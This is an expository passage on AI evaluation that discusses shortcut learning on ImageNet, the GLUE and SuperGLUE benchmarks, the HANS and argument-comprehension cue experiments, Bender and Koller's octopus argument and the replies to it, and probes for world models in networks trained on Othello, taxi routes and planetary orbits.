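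Other experiments showed some of what the networks had learned instead. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard ImageNet network chose the shape 22% of the time and otherwise went by texture. Other researchers found that networks used the background as a clue to the label. Texture and background are shortcuts, like the grey scanner line. They worked on ImageNet's own test, and largely still worked on the rebuilt one, because the images in both came from the same source as the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on images with scrambled textures, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so its design did not make such shortcuts unavoidable.

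Retraining can fix many such failures, so a more demanding test is whether designs that score higher on ImageNet also do better after training on a practical task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. From AlexNet upwards, networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally did better on these datasets too. Among networks that already scored above 70% on ImageNet, most of this benefit disappeared. The last column gives the average gain on the practical task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every measure rescaled to 0–100.

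| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A network that scored ten points higher on ImageNet would score about a fifth of a point higher on the cassava task. The satellite result means little, because nearly every network already scored above 98.5% and had no room to improve. The eye-scan task left plenty of room. The winner of the Kaggle competition scored 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians, while Fang and colleagues' networks scored noticeably lower with their basic settings. Varying the colours and angles of the training images alone added about 0.03.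 With that change, larger images and extra data, a 50-layer network scored 0.896, and a 152-layer network of the same type, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

The two transfer studies, both of which Kornblith worked on, conflict less than they appear to. Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the procedure did not cause the difference in results. But all 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, and none of the six new ones did. Their explanation is that ImageNet accuracy predicts success on other web images but is much less informative about images from a microscope or a clinic.

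This limits the claim in Hardt's essay that "The better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is elsewhere, too." Results from other uses of ImageNet accuracy limit it further. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that link pictures with text, shows that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy misses how their order changes from one dataset to the next. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compares networks' judgements of how badly an image has been distorted with human ratings. Agreement rises with ImageNet accuracy at first and then falls, so shallow networks and those whose training stopped early match people best.

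### From pictures to other problems

The second inference, that an ability carries over to tasks outside the test, holds better for a network's design than for a trained network. A network trained on ImageNet is likely to do poorly on unfamiliar pictures without retraining, as ObjectNet showed. A design that does best on ImageNet will probably do well on other web photographs after retraining, but its performance on medical images is uncertain. Almost all of this evidence concerns sorting images into categories, which is a small part of seeing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) objects to treating ImageNet as a test of general visual understanding at all.

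Unlike Deep Blue, ImageNet offers some evidence for the third inference, that more of the same methods will reach general intelligence. Methods that researchers refined on ImageNet later worked outside image recognition. The network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest used residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers so that engineers can train much deeper networks. AlphaZero's networks used both convolution and residual connections. The transformer, the design behind current language models, also uses residual connections.

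The transformer came out of machine translation research in 2017, and language models learned to handle a wide range of tasks by predicting enormous amounts of text. The ImageNet contest ended the same year with a top-5 error of 2.3%, and the winning network could still only sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

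## GLUE, SuperGLUE and the argument that the field was climbing the wrong hill

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, was released in 2018 and tested each system on nine tasks to avoid the narrowness of a benchmark like ImageNet. A person who knows English can use it for any task that involves English, but most language programs at the time could do only the task they were trained for. A program that did well on all nine might have something closer to a general command of the language. By January 2021, models had outscored people on both GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. By then, other researchers had shown that some high scores on language tests came from shortcuts, and two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, had asked whether the field was climbing the right hill.

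### Two benchmarks in three years

GLUE's tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers took the tasks from existing datasets, kept some of the test answers private and averaged the results into one overall score.

In one item from a task that appears in both benchmarks, the system is given a news sentence saying that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. It has to decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right answer is no. He had a famous riding accident, but the sentence doesn't mention it, so a reader has to separate what the text implies from what they happen to know.

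*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes how quickly scores on GLUE rose. The strongest baseline that had learned only individual words from other text scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, Google's BERT scored 80.2, and by early July 2019 XLNet had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1.

These models got their scores through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a network reads an enormous amount of ordinary text and learns to predict words in it. BERT, for example, learned to fill in hidden words. In the second, fine-tuning, the network trains on the examples that come with each task. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning helped most where examples were scarce, and GLUE made this transfer from pretraining easy to see. The best accuracy on the task with the Reeve item, which has about 2,500 training examples, rose from 56%,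 close to guessing, to 86%.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because the human score came from non-experts who had to rely mostly on their general knowledge of English, while the models had seen up to hundreds of thousands of examples from the same datasets. GLUE also included sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 on these and the best models 0.42. Wang and colleagues reported this in the paper where they retired GLUE's headline score as a measure of progress.

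SuperGLUE kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six more. Its designers asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and dropped the tasks on which a BERT-based system already did too well. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in machine learning. Within months Google's T5 scored 88.9, more than 20 points above BERT and just below the human score of 89.8. T5 had a similar network and training objective to BERT's and differed mainly in scale. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score and called this "an important milestone toward general AI."

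### Right answers from overlapping words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. MNLI, the largest inference dataset in GLUE, has about 393,000 training pairs. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for given premises. A model could get many of these pairs right by checking whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge", but a model that only checks for shared words would also conclude that it implies "The judge paid the actor".

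McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models were doing this. They identified three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise implies any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise implies any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it.

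For each rule, they wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They used common, plausible word combinations so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. They then fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and tested it on HANS. For each rule, the table shows an example where the rule fails, how often MNLI's training pairs support or contradict it, and BERT's accuracy on the HANS items where it fails.

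| Rule | A case where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

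Guessing would give 50%. On the items where the rules work, BERT was nearly always right. Averaged over both halves of the test, its accuracy would be a little above 50% and would look like guessing, even though the model was consistently making one mistake. The three linguists who tried some of the items averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they weren't relying on overlap.

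The training data did little to steer BERT away from these rules. When every word of a hypothesis appeared in the premise, "it follows" was the right answer 89% of the time. However, such pairs make up only about 0.6% of MNLI, so the rules, applied strictly, can't explain how BERT got 84% of the whole test right. HANS is good evidence that BERT had not learned how word order affects inference, but much weaker evidence about how it got the other MNLI pairs right.

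The failure was fixable. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. It also improved on a separate set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which used different words and a construction that HANS lacks. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of those types and failed completely on others.

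In a follow-up, McCoy and other colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting values of its final layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A researcher choosing among these copies by MNLI score would have had almost no information about which had learned that word order matters.

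In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues reported that larger models with more pretraining did considerably better on HANS, with no special training beyond fine-tuning on the same MNLI data. They attributed this to the models' ability to learn from the few counterexamples in that data. In this case, the methods that raised the leaderboard score also reduced the weakness that the leaderboard had not revealed.

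### Right answers from cue words

HANS covers only a small part of its task, but Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a case in which shortcuts seem to account for a model's whole score.

Each item in the test, which is not part of GLUE, has a reason, a claim and two statements, and the task is to choose the statement that connects the reason to the claim. In one item the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, while the wrong one, that they all do, would support the opposite claim. BERT's best run got 77% of the items right, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious of such a high score because the items require knowledge about things like monopolies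 and search engines that the training examples don't supply.

They found that certain words appeared more often in the right statement than in the wrong one. The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of items, and the statement containing it was right in 61% of those. On the test portion alone, that second figure was only 52%, so BERT must have been combining "not" with subtler cues.

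To test how well a model could score using only such cues, Niven and Kao removed the reason and the claim and showed BERT just the two statements. Without an argument to complete, the question is meaningless, but BERT's best run still got 71%. Restoring only the reason raised the best result by four points, and restoring only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues explain the entire 77%. That sum is unreliable because each figure is the best of 20 runs, and the typical results don't add up in the same way.

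Their other experiment is more convincing. For every item they made a twin with the opposite claim, so that the wrong statement became the right one. In the twin of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that uses only the statements must give the same answer to an item and its twin, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores exactly 50%, whatever cues it uses. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on items paired with their twins, its best run got 53% and its average was 50%.

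Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension." That fairly describes what it learned from those 1,210 training examples, but it doesn't show that such a model could never learn to follow an argument, because the original examples gave it so little reason to read the claim. BERT did beat chance when its training also included opposite claims, though Niven and Kao attributed that to other regularities in the wording.

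Both experiments show that the first of the three inferences, that a score reflects the tested ability, can be badly wrong even when the test answers are private and nobody has cheated.

### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) cited both experiments but made a more ambitious claim, that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

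The argument depends on their definitions. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Communicative intent* is what a speaker is trying to achieve, and it concerns something outside language, such as the physical world, a bank account or an imaginary place. *Meaning* is the relation between the two, defined as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression is working out *i* from *e*.

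*Conventional meaning* lies between them. It is the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever people use it. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here". The conventional meaning is that the room's temperature is low. The guest's intent may be to get the host to close a window. The host works out that intent by combining the conventional meaning with other information, such as the open window and the guest's shivering.

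Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain expressions, but not the intents behind them or the objects and situations they refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that the data do not carry enough information to learn how expressions relate to either intents or conventional meanings. Most critics accept that the intents are missing from the data, but question whether this prevents a sufficiently good learner from inferring them.

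Bender and Koller support the conclusion with research on children, who don't seem to learn language just by hearing it. In one study, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another, English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a speaker but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These findings are more informative about how children learn than about what is possible for a program, which may read more text than any child could hear.

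### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

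O does well at small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B gets on with it. O can't try it, since he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He may have noticed that B often answers such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be satisfied with that reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has to reason about sticks and bears in a situation he has never seen anyone discuss, and Bender and Koller say he will fail.

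Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One of its five answers began by advising the victim to "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five). They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model.

Bender and Koller give a simpler example, with less room for argument over what counts as a good reply. A model is trained on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but it never sees a program running. Someone then asks it to run a program and report the output. They agree that this is unfair, and argue that it is unfair because the text of a program does not include information about what the program does.

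### How to tell which hill it is

The last part of their argument distinguishes two ways of judging progress. From the bottom up, a field is doing well if researchers keep solving the problems they set themselves. Language research in 2020 was doing very well by that standard, with new records on many tasks every year. From the top down, a field is doing well if those solutions bring it nearer to its distant goal, such as a system that understands English as people do, and scores can rise steadily whether or not that is happening.

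Bender and Koller point to the field's history. Researchers first wrote grammars and knowledge bases by hand, then moved to statistical methods, then to neural networks. Each generation felt it was making constant progress on relevant problems, but each earlier approach eventually ran into faults its methods couldn't fix, and people came to regard it as obsolete.

That history supports caution, but it doesn't show that the earlier climbs were wasted. The statistical methods brought the datasets and scoring rules that later researchers used to recognise that neural networks were better. Nor does it identify the next approach to fail. Bender and Koller concede that people can tell only in hindsight whether they were on the right hill. This is the caution behind the first-step fallacy, with the difference that Bender and Koller also suggest what climbers can do in the meantime:

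1. Be humble about language, and keep asking top-down questions.
2. Know the limits of each task. Questions that people write for pay are unlike questions that anyone wanted answered, and a system that agrees with the official answers more often than people agree with one another has probably found an accidental pattern.
3. Value the work of creating new tasks carefully.
4. Test a system on many tasks, since conventional meaning doesn't depend on the task. They call SuperGLUE a good step in this direction.
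5. Analyse successes as well as errors, to check that a system is right for the right reasons.

Researchers can follow all five without accepting anything Bender and Koller say about meaning. Niven and Kao had already done the last one, as had McCoy and colleagues.

If people apply the advice about suspiciously high scores to every success, nothing can refute the claim that a system lacks understanding. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern what she would conclude if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that she had helped to propose. To answer an item, a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. In one SuperGLUE item, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, which Pete put in his book, and the pronoun is the first word of "He should have been more truthful." Morgenstern replied that the test would not be the test its designers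 had thought it was. She was largely right, because researchers later found accidental patterns that made the items easier than intended, and by 2019 systems were scoring about 90% on GLUE's version. But a skeptic could give the same reply to any success. An experiment like Niven and Kao's avoids this problem because it specifies the suspected shortcut and removes it, leaving a test that BERT could have passed.

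### What the leaderboards rewarded

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, raised a similar concern without relying on a theory of meaning. His goal was a model that, like people, learns language from little data and applies it to new situations. He argued that GLUE and SuperGLUE encourage progress in a direction "at best orthogonal" to that goal, so scores could keep rising without models getting any closer to it.

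One problem is that the leaderboards ignore how much text a model has read. Linzen estimated the amounts for four models released within about a year:

| Model | Date | Words of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion |

He estimated that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, so T5 was trained on at least 1,300 times as many. A leaderboard of such models compares combinations of design, data and computing power. A design that learned well from 50 million words would rank far below T5 and few people would notice it, even though it might be on the lower slopes of the higher of the two peaks.

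The other problem is the random split between training and test examples, which rewards models for finding whatever patterns a dataset happens to contain. When crowd workers have to write a sentence that contradicts another, they often insert "not". Models learn that "not" signals a contradiction, and they are usually right on the test set. But they would wrongly label "the man is not sleeping" as contradicting "the man is awake".

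Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards because he thought they allow a useful division of labour between people who design tests, people who invent models and people with the computers to train them. He proposed another leaderboard, on which every model would be trained on the same moderate amount of text, in several languages, and then evaluated on tests written by experts. Researchers would not fine-tune models on the benchmark itself, and the scoring would reward models that learned a new task from few examples.

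Models have since moved toward the last of these aims, but not toward learning from moderate amounts of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. It came from the approach Linzen was criticising and had trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person could read in a lifetime. Whether GPT-3 counts against his argument depends on how general intelligence is defined. His objection holds under Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, but under OpenAI's, which concerns the work a system can do, the amount of text matters only for the cost of training.

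### Can a finite set of tasks stand for language?

Raji, Bender and their colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat any benchmark as a measure of general ability. They compare GLUE and ImageNet to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for very light things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They think adding more tasks would not make GLUE a measure of general ability, just as adding more rooms would not let the museum hold everything.

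They give several reasons. The organisers chose the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE from colleagues' suggestions, within practical limits such as licences and simple formats, rather than from a theory of language. The benchmarks cover only English and largely leave out pragmatics, or how people use context to convey more than their words literally mean. They also mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. A person can learn most of English grammar and reuse it everywhere, but there is no end to the facts that might help in understanding a sentence.

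A finite test can still support conclusions about what lies outside it. Examiners can reasonably infer something about how a person will drive on other roads from a test covering a few miles, and researchers do much the same with MNIST's test digits. These inferences work because the sample represents a fairly well-defined population of roads or digits. Nobody knows how to sample from "everything people do with language." GLUE's nine tasks are closer to a convenience sample, so they give weaker support for conclusions about language use in general.

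So the strongest part of the objection is that the tasks were chosen arbitrarily, and their limited number matters less. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE could, in principle, test whether knowledge of language gained on one task carries over to others. But they reject the further claim that it tests general language understanding, let alone Microsoft's claim of a milestone on the way to general AI. For broad abilities, they recommend audits, error analysis, and test suites that map particular skills one at a time.

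### Replies to the octopus

The most thorough reply to Bender and Koller came from Julian Michael, who had helped design both GLUE and SuperGLUE. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) starts with the experiments on GPT-2. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible page that begins with a bear chase need not contain good advice. Similarly, when a researcher asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top two answers were "robin" and "bird". BERT may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have learned only to predict likely text, which is a different task from stating the truth. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

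GPT-3 soon did better on the same examples. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of Bender and Koller's prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, after he adjusted the wording, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The arithmetic result counts directly against Bender and Koller's statement that such sums were beyond any pure language model, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. The bear result is weaker evidence, because GPT-3's training text probably included plenty of advice on handling bears, and the example was supposed to be about working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

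Bender replied in the conference's online chat that the story was meant to show what was missing from O's input, and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. If so, GPT-3's performance doesn't count against the argument, but the octopus's failure doesn't count as evidence for it either. Readers who doubt that O would fail still need a reason to accept the conclusion, which the story only illustrates.

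Michael's main objection is that the argument may prove too much. If a learner could never discover anything absent from its data, nobody could infer hidden causes from their effects, but statistical models do this routinely. The hidden Markov models that won DARPA's speech contests assume that unobserved states produce the sounds, and under suitable conditions a program can recover the pattern of those states from the sounds alone. It can't recover people's names for the states this way, but a short list of labels will supply them.

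Michael applies this to O, an octopus who has learned from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out. O has no idea what "light" or "warm" looks like. He comes ashore, and A shows him an example of each end of each scale. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael thinks O must have learned the word partly under water and partly on land. Bender said in the chat that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could combine it with the structure of text and learn a lot, so the dispute is then about how much contact with the world a learner needs.

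The Java example suggests that it might be small, and that ordinary text may already contain it. Programmers write tests that state what a piece of code should produce, such as that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. To predict the end of such a line, a model has to work out what the code does, or at least benefits from doing so. Bender and Koller anticipated this argument and answered that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, in which case it would have partial grounding as well as form. Michael replied that nobody has to point the tests out, because completing them is part of predicting the text. If he is right, Bender and Koller's claim about pure form could be true and still not apply to a model trained on real code, or on web text that includes many worked sums and answered questions.

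Some doubts remain after these replies. A model that only observes may not be able to tell causes from correlations, so its predictions could fail when circumstances change. Michael also points out that nothing in particular about training on text would make a model distinguish true statements from those that encyclopedias, newspapers or schoolteachers commonly make. These groups of statements overlap heavily, but the difference matters to someone who wants the truth.

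Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict them. A program would have to learn to translate using only separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations, and do as well as programs trained on translations. But they suggested that this might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding, so even a clear success might not have settled the question. Language models now translate well between major languages, but their training text includes many translated documents, so they do not meet the conditions Bender and Koller described.

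Bender has kept to her position. In 2021 she co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and in 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book attacking claims made for the technology. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes teaching Bender and Koller's argument to undergraduates and recommends that students work through the natural counterarguments.

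### Wrong about meaning, right about the hill?

Bender and Koller's title and conclusion combine a claim about meaning with a claim about whether the field is climbing the right hill, but a person can accept either claim without the other. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, rejects their view of meaning. He sees no sharp boundary between how people use words and what the words mean, and he accepts that a model with enough data and parameters could in theory become indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. He still writes that "hill climbing works but we're climbing the wrong hill."

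Moore's reasons are practical. Text leaves out much of what people use to understand one another, such as gestures, shared history and the feel of physical objects, and he expected that making up for this with scale alone would be too expensive. Extrapolating from the results of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, he estimated that near-perfect scores on a range of English tasks would take about 100 times PaLM's computing budget, or roughly $1 billion, which he called infeasible. AI companies have since spent far more than that on computing, which weakens his argument about cost but not his point about what text leaves out.

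Even if text alone cannot teach meaning, the field may have been climbing the right hill. Developers could still pretrain a model on text and then add images, conversations with people or the results of running code. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not cover such systems, and that large language models may be important components of a full solution. In that case, progress on GLUE would have taken the field partway up the right hill, with another kind of training needed for the rest. Today's leading chatbots do learn from human ratings of their answers, and many also learn from images and from programs that check their work. Because of this extra training, their abilities are poor evidence against the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, but they are a reason to doubt that the hill was wrong.

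The cue-word experiment would be just as damaging without Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, but it doesn't show how far the method could go. Results since 2019 have been better for the method than its critics expected. Larger models of the same family did better on both HANS and SuperGLUE, and GPT-3 could do sums that Bender and Koller had thought out of reach. None of this was visible in the GLUE scores, where a model that had learned how word order works and one that had not could differ by less than a point.

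Researchers can now also test directly whether a network that only predicts sequences can recover what produced them. They can train a network on sequences from a system whose rules they know, such as a board game or a street map, and look for those rules in what it has learned.

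## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the underlying rule

A system can predict the next item in a sequence without having learned the rule that generates the sequence. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a system has learned the rule, because nobody can write the full rule down. It is easier with a board game, a city's streets or a simulated solar system. Researchers look in networks trained on these for an internal representation of the current situation and how it can change, which they often call a world model.

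Counting how many of a model's predictions are legal is a poor test of whether it has learned the underlying rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and players can choose any column that isn't full. All seven columns are open in more than 99% of possible positions, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move.

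### Othello: a board inside the network

Some of the best evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on all the earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

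On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on each square from the numbers the network computes while making a prediction. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler probe was right on 99.6% of squares when it classified pieces as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" instead of black or white.

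A probe might read information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed the colour of one disc and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. Such edits work even for boards that no legal game could reach, which memorised correlations would not cover. Lists of moves were enough for this network to recover the board, whether or not Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning is right.

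However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler shortcuts are enough by then, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still changed the late-game predictions, so the network probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

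### Taxi routes and the same-state test

Vafa and colleagues took real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a string of compass directions. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths to mimic traffic, and on random walks.

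All three networks proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. For pairs of points not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases.

The researchers then tested whether a network treats two routes to the same place as the same state. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same destination, any legal continuation for one is legal for the other. The test samples continuations in which the network gives every turn a probability above 1% after the first route, then checks whether every turn is also above 1% after the second. A perfect score is 1.

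They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The last five columns show the share of valid routes at each detour probability.

| Training routes | Same-state score | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
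| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes include at least one. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make it fail. This network would still have ranked first on a leaderboard for finding the shortest route.

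To see what map the random-walk network had learned, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 of its routes and drew the streets they implied. Their program added false streets only when it could not draw a route with real ones. The map still had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

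### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and concluded that it does contain a faithful map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network almost perfectly. They then changed that location inside the network to a different corner beside the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn was correct for the new corner. It was never correct without the edit, and it was correct 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection.

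Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network fails because it stops tracking its location accurately. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true location weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. The map-drawing test produced many such rides because its start and end points were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training.

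The same-state test is also sensitive to unfamiliar rides. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had correctly placed both taxis at the same corner, yet 94 pairs failed the test. Those failures arose later, when the continuations led the network into rides unlike those in its training data.

When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct location after every turn, the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a harsher version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but much of the failure remained even with this help. The original verdict is much better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with traffic, although both networks did encode the direction of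 the destination.

Longer training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. Their standard network scored 0.65 on the same-state test and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% detours. When they also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95%. Their test routes differed from those of Vafa and colleagues, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

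Training data made a larger difference than either change, and did so in Othello too. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games did well on the same-state test, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

### Orbits without gravity

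Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their next test from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

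Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (where 1 is a perfect fit). To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they designed an *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some answers over others when several fit the data.

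To apply the probe to Othello, the researchers randomly label each board 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and have it label other sequences. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to two that lead to different boards. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labellings, since a network could get any single one right by luck. For planets, the labels are numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities.

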